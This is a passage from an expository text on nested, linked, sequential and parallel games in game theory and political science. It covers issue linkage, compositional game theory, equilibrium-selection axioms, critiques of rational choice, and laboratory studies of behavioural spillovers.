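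Pooled punishment uses spare threat from one game in another. Interconnected games can also work by letting countries give way on different issues. *Linking of Repeated Games* (Folmer and von Mouche, 2007) gives an example with two issues that mirror each other. The countries are North and South, and North's payoff is listed first.

| Issue 1 | South concedes | South refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **North concedes** | 2, 1 | −3, 2 |
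| **North refuses** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

| Issue 2 | South concedes | South refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **North concedes** | 1, 2 | −1, 5 |
| **North refuses** | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each issue is a prisoners' dilemma. The largest joint gain on issue 1 comes when South alone concedes. North then gets 5 and South loses 1. South would never agree to that on issue 1 alone, since it gets 0 with no agreement. On issue 2 the positions are reversed. If South concedes on issue 1 and North on issue 2, each gets 5 − 1 = 4, compared with 3 if both concede on both issues.

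The exchange is also easier to sustain. To sustain mutual concessions on the issues separately, both countries need a discount factor of at least 0.6. In the exchange, a country that breaks its promise gains only 1 by withholding its concession and loses 4 in every later round, so a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. Belgian leaders who took turns winning made the same kind of bargain over time.

Folmer and von Mouche prove that when the issues mirror each other exactly and the best joint result on each would leave someone worse off than having no agreement, linking always makes possible outcomes that both sides prefer. They also prove that linking adds no outcomes when the games are identical or proportional, as in Bernheim and Whinston's analysis. Between these cases the result varies. In one of their examples, linking adds new possible outcomes, but none that improves on the best separate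 agreements for both players. Their results concern what very patient players could achieve, so they don't show how patient real governments would have to be.

One of their real examples is the deal between the European Union and Russia over the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. After the United States withdrew from Kyoto in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the EU accepted Russia's terms for joining the WTO, and Russia ratified Kyoto that autumn. As the theory requires, each side cared more about a different issue, the EU about the treaty and Russia about trade. Russia still had to settle with the WTO's other members and didn't join until 2012.

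Linkage between states can spread failure just as linkage between firms can. Suppose two governments have the discount factor of 0.40 from the earlier table, trade is game A, and emissions are game B. Their trade agreement holds if it stands alone. If they enforce the emissions agreement with trade sanctions, neither agreement survives. A government whose parliament refuses to ratify the emissions cuts would also lose its trade deal, even though it never meant to cheat.

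With many countries, a linked agreement can also drive out members that a separate one would have kept. Suppose that ten countries share research, and that each member gains 0.5 for every country in the club, or 5 with all ten. Each could also cut its emissions, which would make it lose 4 on balance and give each of the other nine a benefit of 1, so no country cuts on its own. If the club admits only countries that cut, and all ten join, each gets 5 − 4 + 9 = 10, twice as much as before. But the club is less secure, because joining now pays only if more than eight countries belong, whereas sharing research used to be worthwhile whatever the others did. The countries are now in a stag hunt.

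If the cut instead costs 7 for four of the countries, those four leave, since membership is worth at most 5. The remaining six then gain only 3 each from the smaller club, less than the 4 that their cuts cost, so they leave too. The emissions agreement fails, as it would have without the link, and so does the research club, which all ten countries wanted.

Countries that foresee this will not agree to the link. Carraro and Marchiori therefore treat the link as something countries choose, and ask when they would vote for it before negotiations begin. In the illustration, ten countries with low costs would all vote for it if each trusted the others to join. If four of the ten instead have high costs, all ten should vote to keep the issues separate, including the six that most want the emissions cuts.

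## Nested, sequential and parallel games compared

Countries that vote on whether to tie a research club to emissions cuts are deciding how to join two games. The two standard ways to join games in game theory are to play them in sequence or in parallel. Nesting connects games differently, although the three are easy to confuse.

### Three ways to join the same two games

In the *parallel composition* of two games, A and B, every player chooses in both games before learning what happens in either. Any option in A can go with any option in B, and a player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from A and B.

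In *sequential composition*, A ends, everyone learns its result, and then B begins. Payoffs still add up, though B's may count for less because they come later. A plan for B now specifies a move for every possible result of A. *Tadelis Chapter 9 multistage games* (2020), an online copy of a chapter from Steven Tadelis's textbook, calls a finite series of such games among the same players a *multistage game*.

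Two games are *nested* if the payoffs, options or rules of one depend on the other, for instance because a single move counts in both.

For example, let the same two people play two games, A and B, where A is the prisoners' dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and B is a stag hunt. In B, the hunters each get 8 if they both keep their places and 4 if they both chase rabbits. If only one keeps their place, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets 6.

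| How the games are joined | Equilibria in fixed choices |
|---|---|
| Side by side | Both defect in the dilemma. In the hunt, both keep their places or both chase rabbits. |
| Dilemma first, then the hunt | The same, and also cooperation in the dilemma followed by a successful hunt, if the discount factor is at least ¼. |
| One move counts in both | Both cooperate in both games, or both defect in both. |

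If one move counts in both games, the combined payoffs are T = 4 + 6 = 10, R = 3 + 8 = 11, P = 2 + 4 = 6 and S = 1 + 2 = 3, which form an assurance game. If both players cooperate, an observer who saw only the dilemma would see each of them choose the option that is worse for them whatever the other does.

When the dilemma comes first, the players can agree to hunt the stag only if both cooperated, and otherwise to chase rabbits. A player who defects then gains 1 in the dilemma but loses 4 in the hunt. The threat is credible in the usual sense, because a player who expects the other to chase rabbits has no reason to do anything else. But the punisher also loses 4, so after a defection both players might prefer to ignore it and hunt the stag. The threat also works only if the dilemma comes first. If the hunt came first, no later game could be used to punish defection in the dilemma, and both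 players would defect.

Game theorists solve a sequence like this backward, starting with the last game. The hunt that follows each outcome of the dilemma is a *subgame*, a part of the game tree that can be solved alone because all the players know when they have reached it. They can then replace each subgame with the payoffs the players expect from it. With a discount factor of 1, the plan above adds 8 to R and 4 to each of the other payoffs in the dilemma, giving T = 8, R = 11, P = 6 and S = 5. This turns the first game into an assurance game with variable payoffs, as nesting would.

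Tsebelis therefore has good reason to open the chapter on variable payoffs by comparing games in multiple arenas with subgames. The hunt can be solved on its own, but solving the dilemma requires first working out what the players will do in the hunt. Like the dilemma, a game in the principal arena usually can't be solved on its own, and often the players never reach a later point when everyone knows what happened in the other arena.

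### When the parts can be solved alone

The first row of the table is an example of a general result. Suppose player i's total payoff is uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b), where a is everyone's choices in A and b is everyone's choices in B. If a* is an equilibrium of A and b* is an equilibrium of B, then a* and b* together are an equilibrium of the whole. Because a* and b* are equilibria, no player can raise the first term by changing their choice in A or the second by changing their choice in B, so no player can raise the total by changing either or both.

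The reverse also holds. At an equilibrium of the whole, nobody gains by changing only their choice in A, so the choices in A are an equilibrium of A, and the same is true of B. The equilibria of the whole are therefore exactly the combinations of an equilibrium of A with an equilibrium of B. Two leaders who play two separate games of chicken have three equilibria in each and nine altogether, including two in which each leader wins one dispute.

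The proof uses both conditions. If a player's total payoff were not the sum of separate payoffs from each game, a change in A could alter what b* was worth. If the options in one game depended on the choice made in the other, a player might be unable to choose both a* and b*. When both conditions hold, an analyst can study one game and ignore the other, even if the same people play both. Pooled punishment is an exception only because firms meet repeatedly and see each other's conduct in every market before the next round.

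### An amateur between two chess masters

An old puzzle seems to contradict the theorem. An amateur plays two chess masters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. The amateur copies the first master's move onto the second board, then copies the second master's reply onto the first, and continues this way. The masters are in effect playing each other, so the amateur either wins one game and loses the other or draws both.

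van Benthem, Ghosh and Liu (2007), in *Modelling Simultaneous Games with Dynamic Logic*, mention this kind of *copycat* strategy as something computer scientists use when they model processes that run side by side. It depends on a feature that parallel composition excludes, because the amateur's move on one board depends on what has just happened on the other.

Copying does not raise the score that a perfect player could guarantee. By a theorem usually credited to Ernst Zermelo, either one colour can force a win in chess or both can force at least a draw. A perfect player with White on one board and Black on the other could therefore guarantee at least one point out of two by playing each board separately. By copying, the amateur gets the same point without being able to play well. If each master offers odds of three to one against the amateur, who stakes 1 on each board, one win and one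 loss bring in 3 and cost 1.

More generally, an equilibrium of game A combined with an equilibrium of game B remains an equilibrium when players can watch both games. If everyone else plays A without regard to B, what happens in B gives a player no reason to choose differently in A. Observation matters when the others do respond, as with the threat to spoil the stag hunt, because this adds new equilibria to the old ones. It also matters when the same hidden fact affects both games. For example, a union leader who sees an employer give way to another union learns something about the employer's finances.

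### An election and a negotiation

The composite game for the Belgian leaders shows how much depends on who knows what and when. In that game, w is the weight each leader gives to followers who would rather have no deal. Suppose an election will set w for both leaders at 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances (the numbers are again illustrative).

| w | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Chicken |
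| 0.2 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | Deadlock |

If the leaders don't care about the voters, the election and the talks are separate, and the leaders play the chicken game in the first row whoever wins. If they do care and negotiate after the election, they know whether they are playing chicken, in which one of them gives way, or deadlock, in which the talks break down, so the chance of a breakdown is one half.

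If the leaders negotiate before the election, each averages the payoffs over its two possible results. The payoffs are linear in w, so these averages equal the payoffs at w = 0.5, which form a prisoners' dilemma, even though neither election result would produce one. Both leaders defect, and the talks always fail. Each gets 2, compared with an average of 2.75 if they negotiated after the election, counting the winner and loser of the chicken game equally.

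Leaders sometimes do better by settling before an election, while neither knows how angry the voters are, than by waiting for the result. Suppose that the election instead sets w at 0 or 0.6. If the leaders wait, they play chicken or a prisoners' dilemma, and their average payoff is 2.6. If they settle beforehand, w averages 0.3, so they still play chicken, and their average payoff is 2.85.

When only one leader is informed, the other can gain more from it. Suppose again that the value is 0.2 or 0.8, and that leader A has seen a reliable private poll while B knows only the probabilities. B still decides by average payoffs, so B defects whatever A does. A knows when the game is chicken and gives way then, because that yields 1.8 rather than 1.4. B's ignorance in effect commits B to defecting, provided that A knows about it. On average B gets 3.3 and A gets 2.2, whereas both would get 2 without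 the poll.

### Overlapping games and the gas trade

The leaders in this example have one opponent each, while Theresa May had to bargain with several. Alt and Eichengreen (1989) distinguish the two situations in *Parallel and Overlapping Games* and apply the distinction to the European gas trade. They call games *parallel* when the same opponents play each other in several arenas at the same time. Games are *overlapping* when one player faces different opponents at the same time and the strategy chosen against one limits the strategies available against another.

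Their parallel games are a special case of games played side by side, which can also involve different opponents. By the theorem above, playing such games together adds nothing to playing them separately if the players meet once, the payoffs add up, and players can choose freely in each game. Overlapping games don't meet the last condition, so they are nested even if the players meet only once.

In the early 1980s, gas companies in West Germany, France and Italy signed contracts to buy Siberian gas for about 25 years. Such contracts usually require the buyer to pay for a minimum amount every year, so each one left less demand for gas from Norway or Algeria.

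Suppose a buyer needs one contract worth 10, which would cost a Soviet seller 4 to supply and a Norwegian seller 6. If the buyer could deal only with the Soviet seller and they split the gain equally, the price would be 7. But the Norwegian seller will accept anything above 6, so the buyer has no reason to pay the Soviet seller more than 6. The Norwegian game lowers the price in the Soviet game, even if the buyer never signs with the Norwegian seller. Someone who studied only the Soviet negotiations would conclude that the Soviet side had bargained badly.

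European governments also faced an overlapping game, because they could not satisfy Moscow and Washington with the same decision. Washington opposed the pipeline that would carry the Siberian gas, and in June 1982 Ronald Reagan extended American sanctions to European firms that made equipment for it under American licences. The European governments stood by their firms' contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

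### Logics of what players can force

Logicians and computer scientists have tried to state general rules for building large games out of small ones. The oldest of these theories is game logic, which Rohit Parikh devised in the 1980s. It deals with what a player can guarantee against any opposition. The expression ⟨a⟩φ means that the player has a strategy in game a that makes the statement φ true at the end. For two games in sequence, written a;b, the rule is

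⟨a;b⟩φ = ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩φ.

In game logic, a player can guarantee φ by playing game a and then game b if, in a, they can guarantee reaching a position from which they can guarantee φ in b. This rule formalizes backward reasoning. Game logic also has operations for choosing which game to play, repeating a game and swapping the players' roles.

Parikh's logic has no operation for playing games side by side. Netchitailov (2000), in *An Extension of Game Logic with Parallel Operators*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, set out to add one, drawing on how computer scientists describe processes that run at the same time. Van Benthem and colleagues (2007) work with players' *powers*, the sets of results within which a player can keep the game. If a player can guarantee at least a draw in one game and a win in another, the player can guarantee both when the games are played together. They prove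 that their system is complete, meaning that its rules can derive every statement that is true in all such games.

Models where players can't communicate between games can't represent the copycat strategy, in which a player uses one opponent's moves against another. Ghosh, Ramanujam and Simon (2010), in *Playing Extensive Form Games in Parallel*, give a logic that covers sequential and parallel games and can express this strategy.

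For political questions, the main gap in these logics is that they describe players' powers but not their payoffs. In chicken, a description of powers shows only that neither driver can force the other to swerve and that each can avoid a crash only by swerving. The description is the same whether a driver would find swerving mildly embarrassing or unbearable, so it could not reflect a change in w unless the change affected what a leader could do.

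### Open games

*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) presents a newer theory that deals with payoffs and equilibria. It starts from the problem that the equilibria of a large game need not be made up of the equilibria of its parts, as the repeated prisoners' dilemma shows. This seems to make it impossible to solve the parts first and then combine the solutions.

Compositional game theory describes each part of a game as an *open game*, whose equilibria are defined only relative to a *context*. The context consists of what has happened before the part begins and a function that gives the payoff for each move the players might make in that part. This function represents everything that happens afterwards, however complicated.

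An open game has four components. The first is a set of strategies. The second is a rule that determines the players' moves from their observations and strategies. The third is a rule that determines what the game passes back to whoever came before, which the paper calls *coutility*. The fourth specifies which strategies are best replies to which in every possible context. In the paper's example, a person gives a friend money to buy a bottle of champagne. The bottle the friend hands over is the friend's coutility, and it provides the person's utility.

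In the theory of open games, when two games are put in sequence, each has a context made from the other. The second game starts from the result of the first, and the first game's payoffs include whatever the second passes back. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if each is a best reply in the context that the other creates.

Ghani and colleagues describe a tyre maker that sets a price, which two rival car makers observe before they decide how many cars to build. To put numbers on this (as an illustration), let each car need one set of tyres at price t, and let the margin on a car be 12 minus t minus the total number of cars. Tyres cost nothing to make. At a given price, each car maker's best output is (12 − t)/3 when the other does the same, so the tyre maker expects to earn

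t × 2(12 − t)/3.

This formula is the tyre maker's context. It summarises the whole car industry, and the tyre maker needs nothing else to work out that the best price is 6. Each car maker then builds 2 cars and earns 4, and the tyre maker earns 24.

Games played at the same time work similarly, except that each part's context holds the other part's moves fixed. The payoff function can combine the moves in any way, so the total payoff need not be the sum of separate payoffs from each part. For example, two single decisions played in parallel form a prisoners' dilemma under the right payoff function. "Parallel" in this theory therefore means only that neither side sees the other's move, and the theory can represent games whose payoffs depend on another arena. A context is very similar to Tsebelis's variable payoffs, but the theory also specifies how one game produces the payoffs of another.

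The 2016 paper lists several limits of its theory, including that it covers only Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the car makers plan to build 3 cars each if the tyre price is 3 and none at any other price. The tyre maker then does best by charging 3, which earns it 18. Building 3 cars each is the car makers' best response to that price, so this is an equilibrium too. Building nothing at a price of 6 would be foolish, but Nash equilibrium requires the car makers' choices to be best only at the price the tyre maker actually sets. A subgame analysis would rule out the threat.

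The theory also left out chance, private information and games repeated without end. Later papers have added them:

- *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) deals with repetition.
- *Bayesian open games* (2019) extends the theory to players who know different things, like the two leaders of whom only one has seen the poll. Its rule for sequences is still to judge each part in the local context that the other part creates.
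- *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) lets players choose at random, and works through a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a new market.

*A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends the theory to approximate equilibria, in which players may gain a little by changing strategy. If nobody can gain more than 0.1 in game A or more than 0.2 in game B, then nobody can gain more than 0.3 when the two games are played side by side and their payoffs add. The paper also explains that a simpler theory of sequential games was not enough because it took the first game's payoffs as given from outside, when they actually come from the second game.

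The same criticism applies to much of the work on nested games. In the French study, the balance between the coalitions determines the allies' payoffs, but the allies' conduct has no effect on that balance. Open games would let an analyst include such an effect, but the theory offers no guidance on which games to connect.

### Writing everything as one game

An analyst can write any nested game as a single game, provided that someone has already thought of every move and rule change. For the Belgian leaders, the single game would include the voters as players or treat the election as a random event, and w would depend on the result. A change of rules becomes an opening move, followed by a separate subgame for each set of rules that the players could adopt. De Gaulle would first choose whether to call a referendum, and the presidential contest would follow under one system or the other. Overlapping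 games become one game in which some combinations of moves are unavailable.

This is the giant game that Tsebelis calls the conventional approach, and its equilibria are ordinary equilibria. Nested games are therefore not a separate mathematical class. Whether a situation counts as nested depends on which parts the analyst chooses to model separately.

The practical reason to separate a game into parts is that it reduces the size of the analysis. Suppose two players meet in three two-by-two games, one after another. A full plan specifies a first move, a second move for each of the 4 results of the first game, and a third move for each of the 16 results of the first two. Each player therefore has 2 × 2⁴ × 2¹⁶ plans, or about two million, and a table of all the combinations would have more than four trillion cells. Working backwards from the last game requires only 21 small tables, one for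 each situation the players could face.

An analyst can treat the arenas separately without changing the prediction when the theorem's conditions hold, that is, when payoffs add across arenas and choices in one arena do not restrict the options in another. When those conditions fail, the prediction depends on which links between the arenas the analyst has identified and included in the model.

### When outsiders can be left out

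Even a giant game has to leave some people out. Every parliament has journalists, foreign observers and gamblers around it, and an analyst needs a principle for excluding them. One such principle, the small worlds axiom, comes from the study of *refinements*, which are rules for selecting the more sensible equilibria when a game has several. Mertens (1992) named it in *The small worlds axiom for stable equilibria*.

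Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, state a precise condition for a game placed inside a larger one with more players and more options. If the original players' possible strategies and expected payoffs stay the same whatever the new players do, then the larger game's solutions, restricted to the original players, should be the solutions of the original game.

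The original players' payoffs must not depend on the newcomers, but the newcomers' payoffs may depend heavily on the original players. For example, a gambler's payoff depends on a football match, but an analysis of the match can ignore the gambler as long as no player has a stake in the bet. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, call the original players insiders and the newcomers outsiders, and compare them to people upstream and downstream on a river.

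This suggests an order for solving nested games. France had nearly five hundred constituencies in 1978, and the result in one of them hardly ever decided who governed. An analyst can therefore study the national contest first, without considering any particular constituency, and then use that analysis to study the constituency. When activists can remove a leader, their game and the leader's affect each other, so the two have to be solved together.

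Someone with no stake in a game can still change how it is played. Suppose two drivers are playing chicken, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If each chooses at random between going and stopping, they crash a quarter of the time and get 2.5 on average. If a traffic light signals one to go and the other to stop, they never crash and get 3 on average. The light does not alter any payoff, but it lets the drivers coordinate their random choices, which they could not do alone, so it fails the condition. The first-round ranking of two French allies coordinates them in a similar way when it settles which of them withdraws.

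Although the axiom concerns irrelevant players, it also rules out some equilibria. Govindan and Wilson show this with the beer-quiche game. The first player is strong nine times out of ten and otherwise weak, and orders either beer or quiche. The second player sees only the order and decides whether to start a fight. Strong types prefer beer, weak types prefer quiche, neither wants a fight, and the second player wants to fight only weak types. In one equilibrium, both types order quiche because the second player would assume that anyone ordering beer was weak and attack. Since nobody orders beer, nothing contradicts this odd belief.

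Govindan and Wilson then add a separate game between two outsiders. In its only equilibrium outcome, the first outsider takes a safe option. One of that outsider's two unused options would force a beer on the strong type, and the other would force one on the weak type. The safe option is an equilibrium only if the second outsider believes that, if the first deviates, the option affecting the strong type is twice as likely as the other. They also give the weak type a useless extra option that has the same effect as the outsider forcing a beer on the weak type.

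An unexpected beer order is now more likely to come from a strong type than from a weak one. The second player would therefore leave a beer drinker alone, so strong types would order beer and the quiche equilibrium would no longer hold. By the axioms, additions that change nothing for the insiders should not change the solutions, so the quiche equilibrium is not a good solution of the original game either.

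In the 2012 paper, Govindan and Wilson prove that for two-player games with almost any payoffs, this axiom and two others select only equilibria that are stable in Mertens's sense, which roughly means they survive small mistakes in play. The 2025 paper reaches a similar result for any number of players, but it needs a broader version of the axiom and concerns the outcomes of the game more than the strategies behind them. *Metastable Equilibria* develops a weaker standard, which requires an equilibrium to survive small changes in best replies when the game is an independent part of a larger one.

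These results concern who is in the game, while another concerns the order of play and what players find out, which mattered so much in the election example. According to Kalai's *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, equilibria among many nearly anonymous players remain equilibria despite changes in who moves first, leaks of information and even revised choices. Suppose that 10,000 drivers each toss a coin to choose between two equally good roads. The numbers on the two roads will typically differ by about a hundred. A driver who could see everyone else's choice would gain very little, since the emptier road would have only slightly less traffic.

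With two players, the same leak can decide the outcome. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player who sees the other's coin before choosing always wins. Kalai's result is useful for voters because there are many of them, but most players in nested games are party leaders, governments and large firms, each facing only a few others. An analyst therefore has to find out who knew what before deciding which game they were playing.

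## Do players weigh all their games at once?

Even an analyst who has found out exactly who knew what must assume something about how the players used that knowledge. Tsebelis assumes that they put everything together. A party leader who faces a vote in parliament, a meeting of angry activists and an election next spring does whatever is best for all three combined. His explanation of apparently bad choices depends on this assumption, and it has four steps:

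1. Political actors choose the best means to their goals.
2. The actor in question has adequate information.
3. Someone watching one arena sees the actor pass over the option that looks best there.
4. The option the actor chose must therefore be the best one in a wider set of games.

Given the first two steps, Tsebelis calls nested games "the only explanation" for such choices.

### The argument step by step

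The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if the first three steps are true. In the stag hunt, hunters who expect each other to chase rabbits all do so, and each gets 2 when hunting the stag together would have given each of them 4. They know the payoffs, each has made the best reply to the others, and there is no second arena. An observer who thinks they should obviously have hunted the stag has overlooked their lack of trust, and looking for another game would not correct that mistake.

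The observer may also have misjudged what the actor wants in the arena under study. Some Labour activists may have preferred losing a seat to holding it with a moderate. If we call this preference another arena, perhaps the arena of conscience, then "another arena" means only "something the observer left out", and the conclusion is true by definition.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which excludes mistakes from the start. Even if mistakes are as rare as Tsebelis thinks, they may not be rare among puzzling decisions. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 political decisions are mistakes, and another 30 are sound but look bad from outside because they serve a purpose in another arena. Mistakes then make up only 3% of all decisions but half of the puzzling ones.

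Psychologists have also collected decades of evidence that people do not maximise very consistently. The political scientist Gerardo Munck, in *Teoría de los juegos y política comparada* (2001), describes two responses from defenders of rational choice. Purists follow the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that a theory's assumptions can be unrealistic as long as its predictions are good. Pragmatists apply the theory only where people come reasonably close to its assumptions. Munck cites Tsebelis as a pragmatist because he gives five criteria for where the theory applies. Friedman's defence would not help much with the Finnish case, because an account of one vote in 1956 makes no further predictions to check.

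The second step, adequate information, limits the theory more than it first appears to. Tsebelis's own account of the Labour Party depends on MPs being unsure how tough their activists are. In the illustration of that account, an MP who stays moderate and loses the nomination has made a reasonable bet that turned out badly. The choice looks like a blunder to an observer who knows the outcome, and the explanation is that the MP lacked information. Tsebelis's argument applies to the activists, who know what they want, but not to the MP they remove.

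### Is there always another arena?

Suppose an option is worth 10 less than its rival in the principal arena. Choosing it is still rational if it is worth more than 10 extra in another arena, and an analyst who can pick both the arena and the payoff can always make this so. The analyst can explain why the Finnish Socialists stood by Fagerholm by assuming that trouble with the activists would have lowered their payoff by 11, but could have explained dropping him equally well by assuming a loss of 9.

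Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made a broader version of this complaint in their 1994 book *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory*. Their examples came from American politics, including research on why people vote. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter can expect to gain less than the cost of voting, even if that cost is as small as the bus ticket Hovi compares it to. Theorists can explain why people vote anyway by adding a sense of duty to the voter's payoffs. Green and Shapiro objected that when a prediction fails, researchers keep changing their assumptions about actors' goals, information or attitudes to risk until the theory fits. They wanted researchers to name a credible rival explanation in advance and say what evidence would favour it.

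In *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, a hostile review of the book, Johnson (1996) replies that this is how modelling works. The idea of rationality, that people pursue their goals consistently and efficiently, is nearly empty. To apply it, researchers have to add goals, information and constraints. If the resulting model contradicts the evidence, they conclude that some of these were wrong and try again, but keep the assumption of rationality. Johnson adds that researchers can judge theories only against each other, and that Green and Shapiro offer no well-founded rival.

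This is a good defence of a research tradition, but it doesn't support any particular explanation. If a failed model never counts against rationality, a successful one can't count for much in favour of rationality either, particularly if the researcher revised it until it succeeded. Tsebelis built his model of the Labour Party this way, so his explanation depends on whether his additions have testable consequences. If the game is repeated, for example, activists who expect to leave the party soon should be less willing to sacrifice a seat.

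Munck's objection concerns an earlier stage, the choice of which game to write down. He divides modelling into building a model, solving it and testing it. Game theory provides detailed instructions for solving a model, but for building one it provides only a list of what a complete model must contain: the players, the order of their choices, what they know, the possible outcomes, and how each player ranks them. The modeller still has to decide who the players are and what they want. The English version of the article, *Game Theory and Comparative Politics* (2001), calls this a "critical step" for which formal modelling offers no guidance.

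Munck illustrates the result with research on how dictatorships become democracies. The political scientist Adam Przeworski proposed an influential model in 1991, and several others modified it in ways that readers could follow. But other researchers built new models with different actors, choices and payoffs, and rarely compared them with the existing ones. This made it hard to tell which models were rivals and which described different parts of the same process. The two accounts of the Finnish Socialists, one with angry voters and the other with feuding factions, differ in the same way.

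Some defenders of game theory answer that one game can explain whatever another takes as given, which is the aim of nested games. Munck thinks the method eventually reaches a limit, because an analysis of means and ends cannot explain where the ends come from. He also grants that other kinds of theory have the same trouble choosing concepts, and that a formal model at least forces its author to state them. A reader can see at once, for example, that Tsebelis left out the Socialist factions.

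### What would count against a nested game

Researchers can answer the charge of explaining after the fact by measuring the other arena without using the behaviour they want to explain, predicting how that behaviour will differ from case to case, and saying beforehand which result would prove them wrong. The table applies these steps to the book's three main cases.

| Case | Independent measure of the other arena | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
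|---|---|---|---|
| French allies | First-round votes in each constituency | Allies transfer votes better where the coalitions are close and one ally clearly leads | Transfers unrelated to the local balance |
| Labour activists | Labour's majority at the previous election | Activists remove MPs mostly in safe seats | Removals as common in marginal seats |
| Belgian leaders | Opinion polls of each community before talks begin | Leaders harden when their followers care more | Leaders equally firm whatever their followers think |

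Only the French case has gone through such a test, and it passed, though in a single election. The test included a specific rival explanation, the ideological distance between parties, as Green and Shapiro recommend. It also covered hundreds of constituencies where nothing odd happened. This matters because Tsebelis chose his three cases to be as different as possible, but all three involved puzzling behavior. Such cases can show that the theory fits puzzling behavior, but not that it avoids predicting such behavior where none occurs.

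The British account would be weaker if, for example, a third of Labour's seats were safe and only a third of the removals happened in them. The Belgian account is the least secure because nobody has measured the pressure on the leaders separately from what they did. Researchers can't compare cases for a single decision such as the Finnish vote, so they must rely on minutes, letters and memoirs that show what the leaders were worried about at the time.

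Refuting any of these models would not show whether the players weighed the wrong things or did not weigh their games together at all. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows every game the subjects are playing.

### Two games at once in the laboratory

Bednar, Chen and colleagues recruited 212 students at the University of Michigan for *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (2010). Forty-eight played a single game with one partner, and 164 played two different games at the same time, each with a different partner. Partners stayed together for at least 200 rounds, and after that each round had a 90% chance of leading to another.

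All four games gave each player 7 for mutual cooperation. In the table, "defect" means choosing the selfish option, and the last column shows each player's average payoff if the two take turns defecting alone.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Weak alternation | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Strong alternation | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
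| Self-interest | 9 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5.5 |

Partners do best by cooperating in the prisoners' dilemma, taking turns in the two alternation games, and both being selfish in the self-interest game. The payoffs from a student's two games were added together, and neither partner had a stake in what the student did with the other. A student who weighed both games together would therefore have had no reason to let one affect how they played the other.

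But the students were more likely to take turns in the prisoners' dilemma when their other game rewarded taking turns, though steady cooperation would have earned them more. Bednar and colleagues call this a *behavioural spillover*. They distinguish it from *cognitive load*, the general strain of having more to think about, which should have much the same effect whatever the second game is.

*Behavioral spillovers and cognitive load in multiple games*, the published version of the study by Bednar and colleagues, reports that strategies spread from games with low entropy to games with high entropy, but not the reverse. Entropy measures how much a pair's outcomes vary. It is 0 if the pair always reaches the same outcome, 1 if it alternates perfectly between two, and 2 if all four are equally common. Pairs who played only the self-interest game found the best outcome almost immediately, with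 entropies between 0 and 0.04, and took an average of 0.62 seconds per decision. People apparently carry habits from games they find easy into games they find hard.

This result is awkward for Tsebelis. An observer who saw only the prisoners' dilemma would wonder why two students kept taking turns for 6 when they could both have had 7. A follower of Tsebelis would look for another arena and correctly identify the alternation game as the cause. But taking turns in the dilemma is not the best choice for the two games together, so a second arena can influence a choice without making it optimal.

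There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, taking turns can be an equilibrium in a long repeated game, so a student whose partner expected it may have had no better reply, and the error would then be the pair's rather than the student's. Second, the error cost little. One token was worth one cent, so the difference between 6 and 7 tokens a round came to about two dollars over 200 rounds, while students who played two games earned $37.49 on average.

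*Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* (2018) tests more directly which game affects which. Every subject played the same game with two partners for 100 rounds. Then one partnership switched to a new game while the other continued with the old one. When the two games were a prisoners' dilemma and an alternation game, subjects brought strategies from the old game into the new one.

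In other experiments, people carried success from one game to the next. Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta (2012), in *Behavioral spillovers in coordination games*, used two games in which each member of a group chooses how much effort to make. In the minimum-effort game, everyone's payoff depends on the member who makes the least effort, so one person can waste the others' effort. In the median-effort game, it depends on the middle member, and high effort is safer. Groups that had coordinated well in the median game did better when they moved on to the minimum game. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the group's members changed. A bad experience in the minimum game did not harm later play in the median game. They found no such carry-over when subjects played the two games at the same time.

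Some of this may be sensible inference. Someone who has just seen strangers make an effort has learned something about the people in that room, which is useful in the next game even with different partners. People who play the games side by side have no finished result to learn from. The behavior of the Michigan students who took turns in the prisoners' dilemma is harder to defend this way, since they could see from their payoffs every round that they could be doing better.

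Carry-over is not universal either. Bednar and colleagues discuss an experiment by Armin Falk, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter in which people played two identical games with different groups and treated them separately. In another experiment, however, by Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan, people contributed less to a shared project when they were also competing in a market.

### Adding up separate choices

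Research on *choice bracketing* removes the opponent and asks only whether people add up the consequences of several decisions. Someone who brackets broadly considers the decisions together, and someone who brackets narrowly takes them one at a time. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a famous example in 1981. People made two hypothetical choices at once:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
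- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the certain loss together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. Anyone who added the two choices together would therefore avoid the pair that most people chose.

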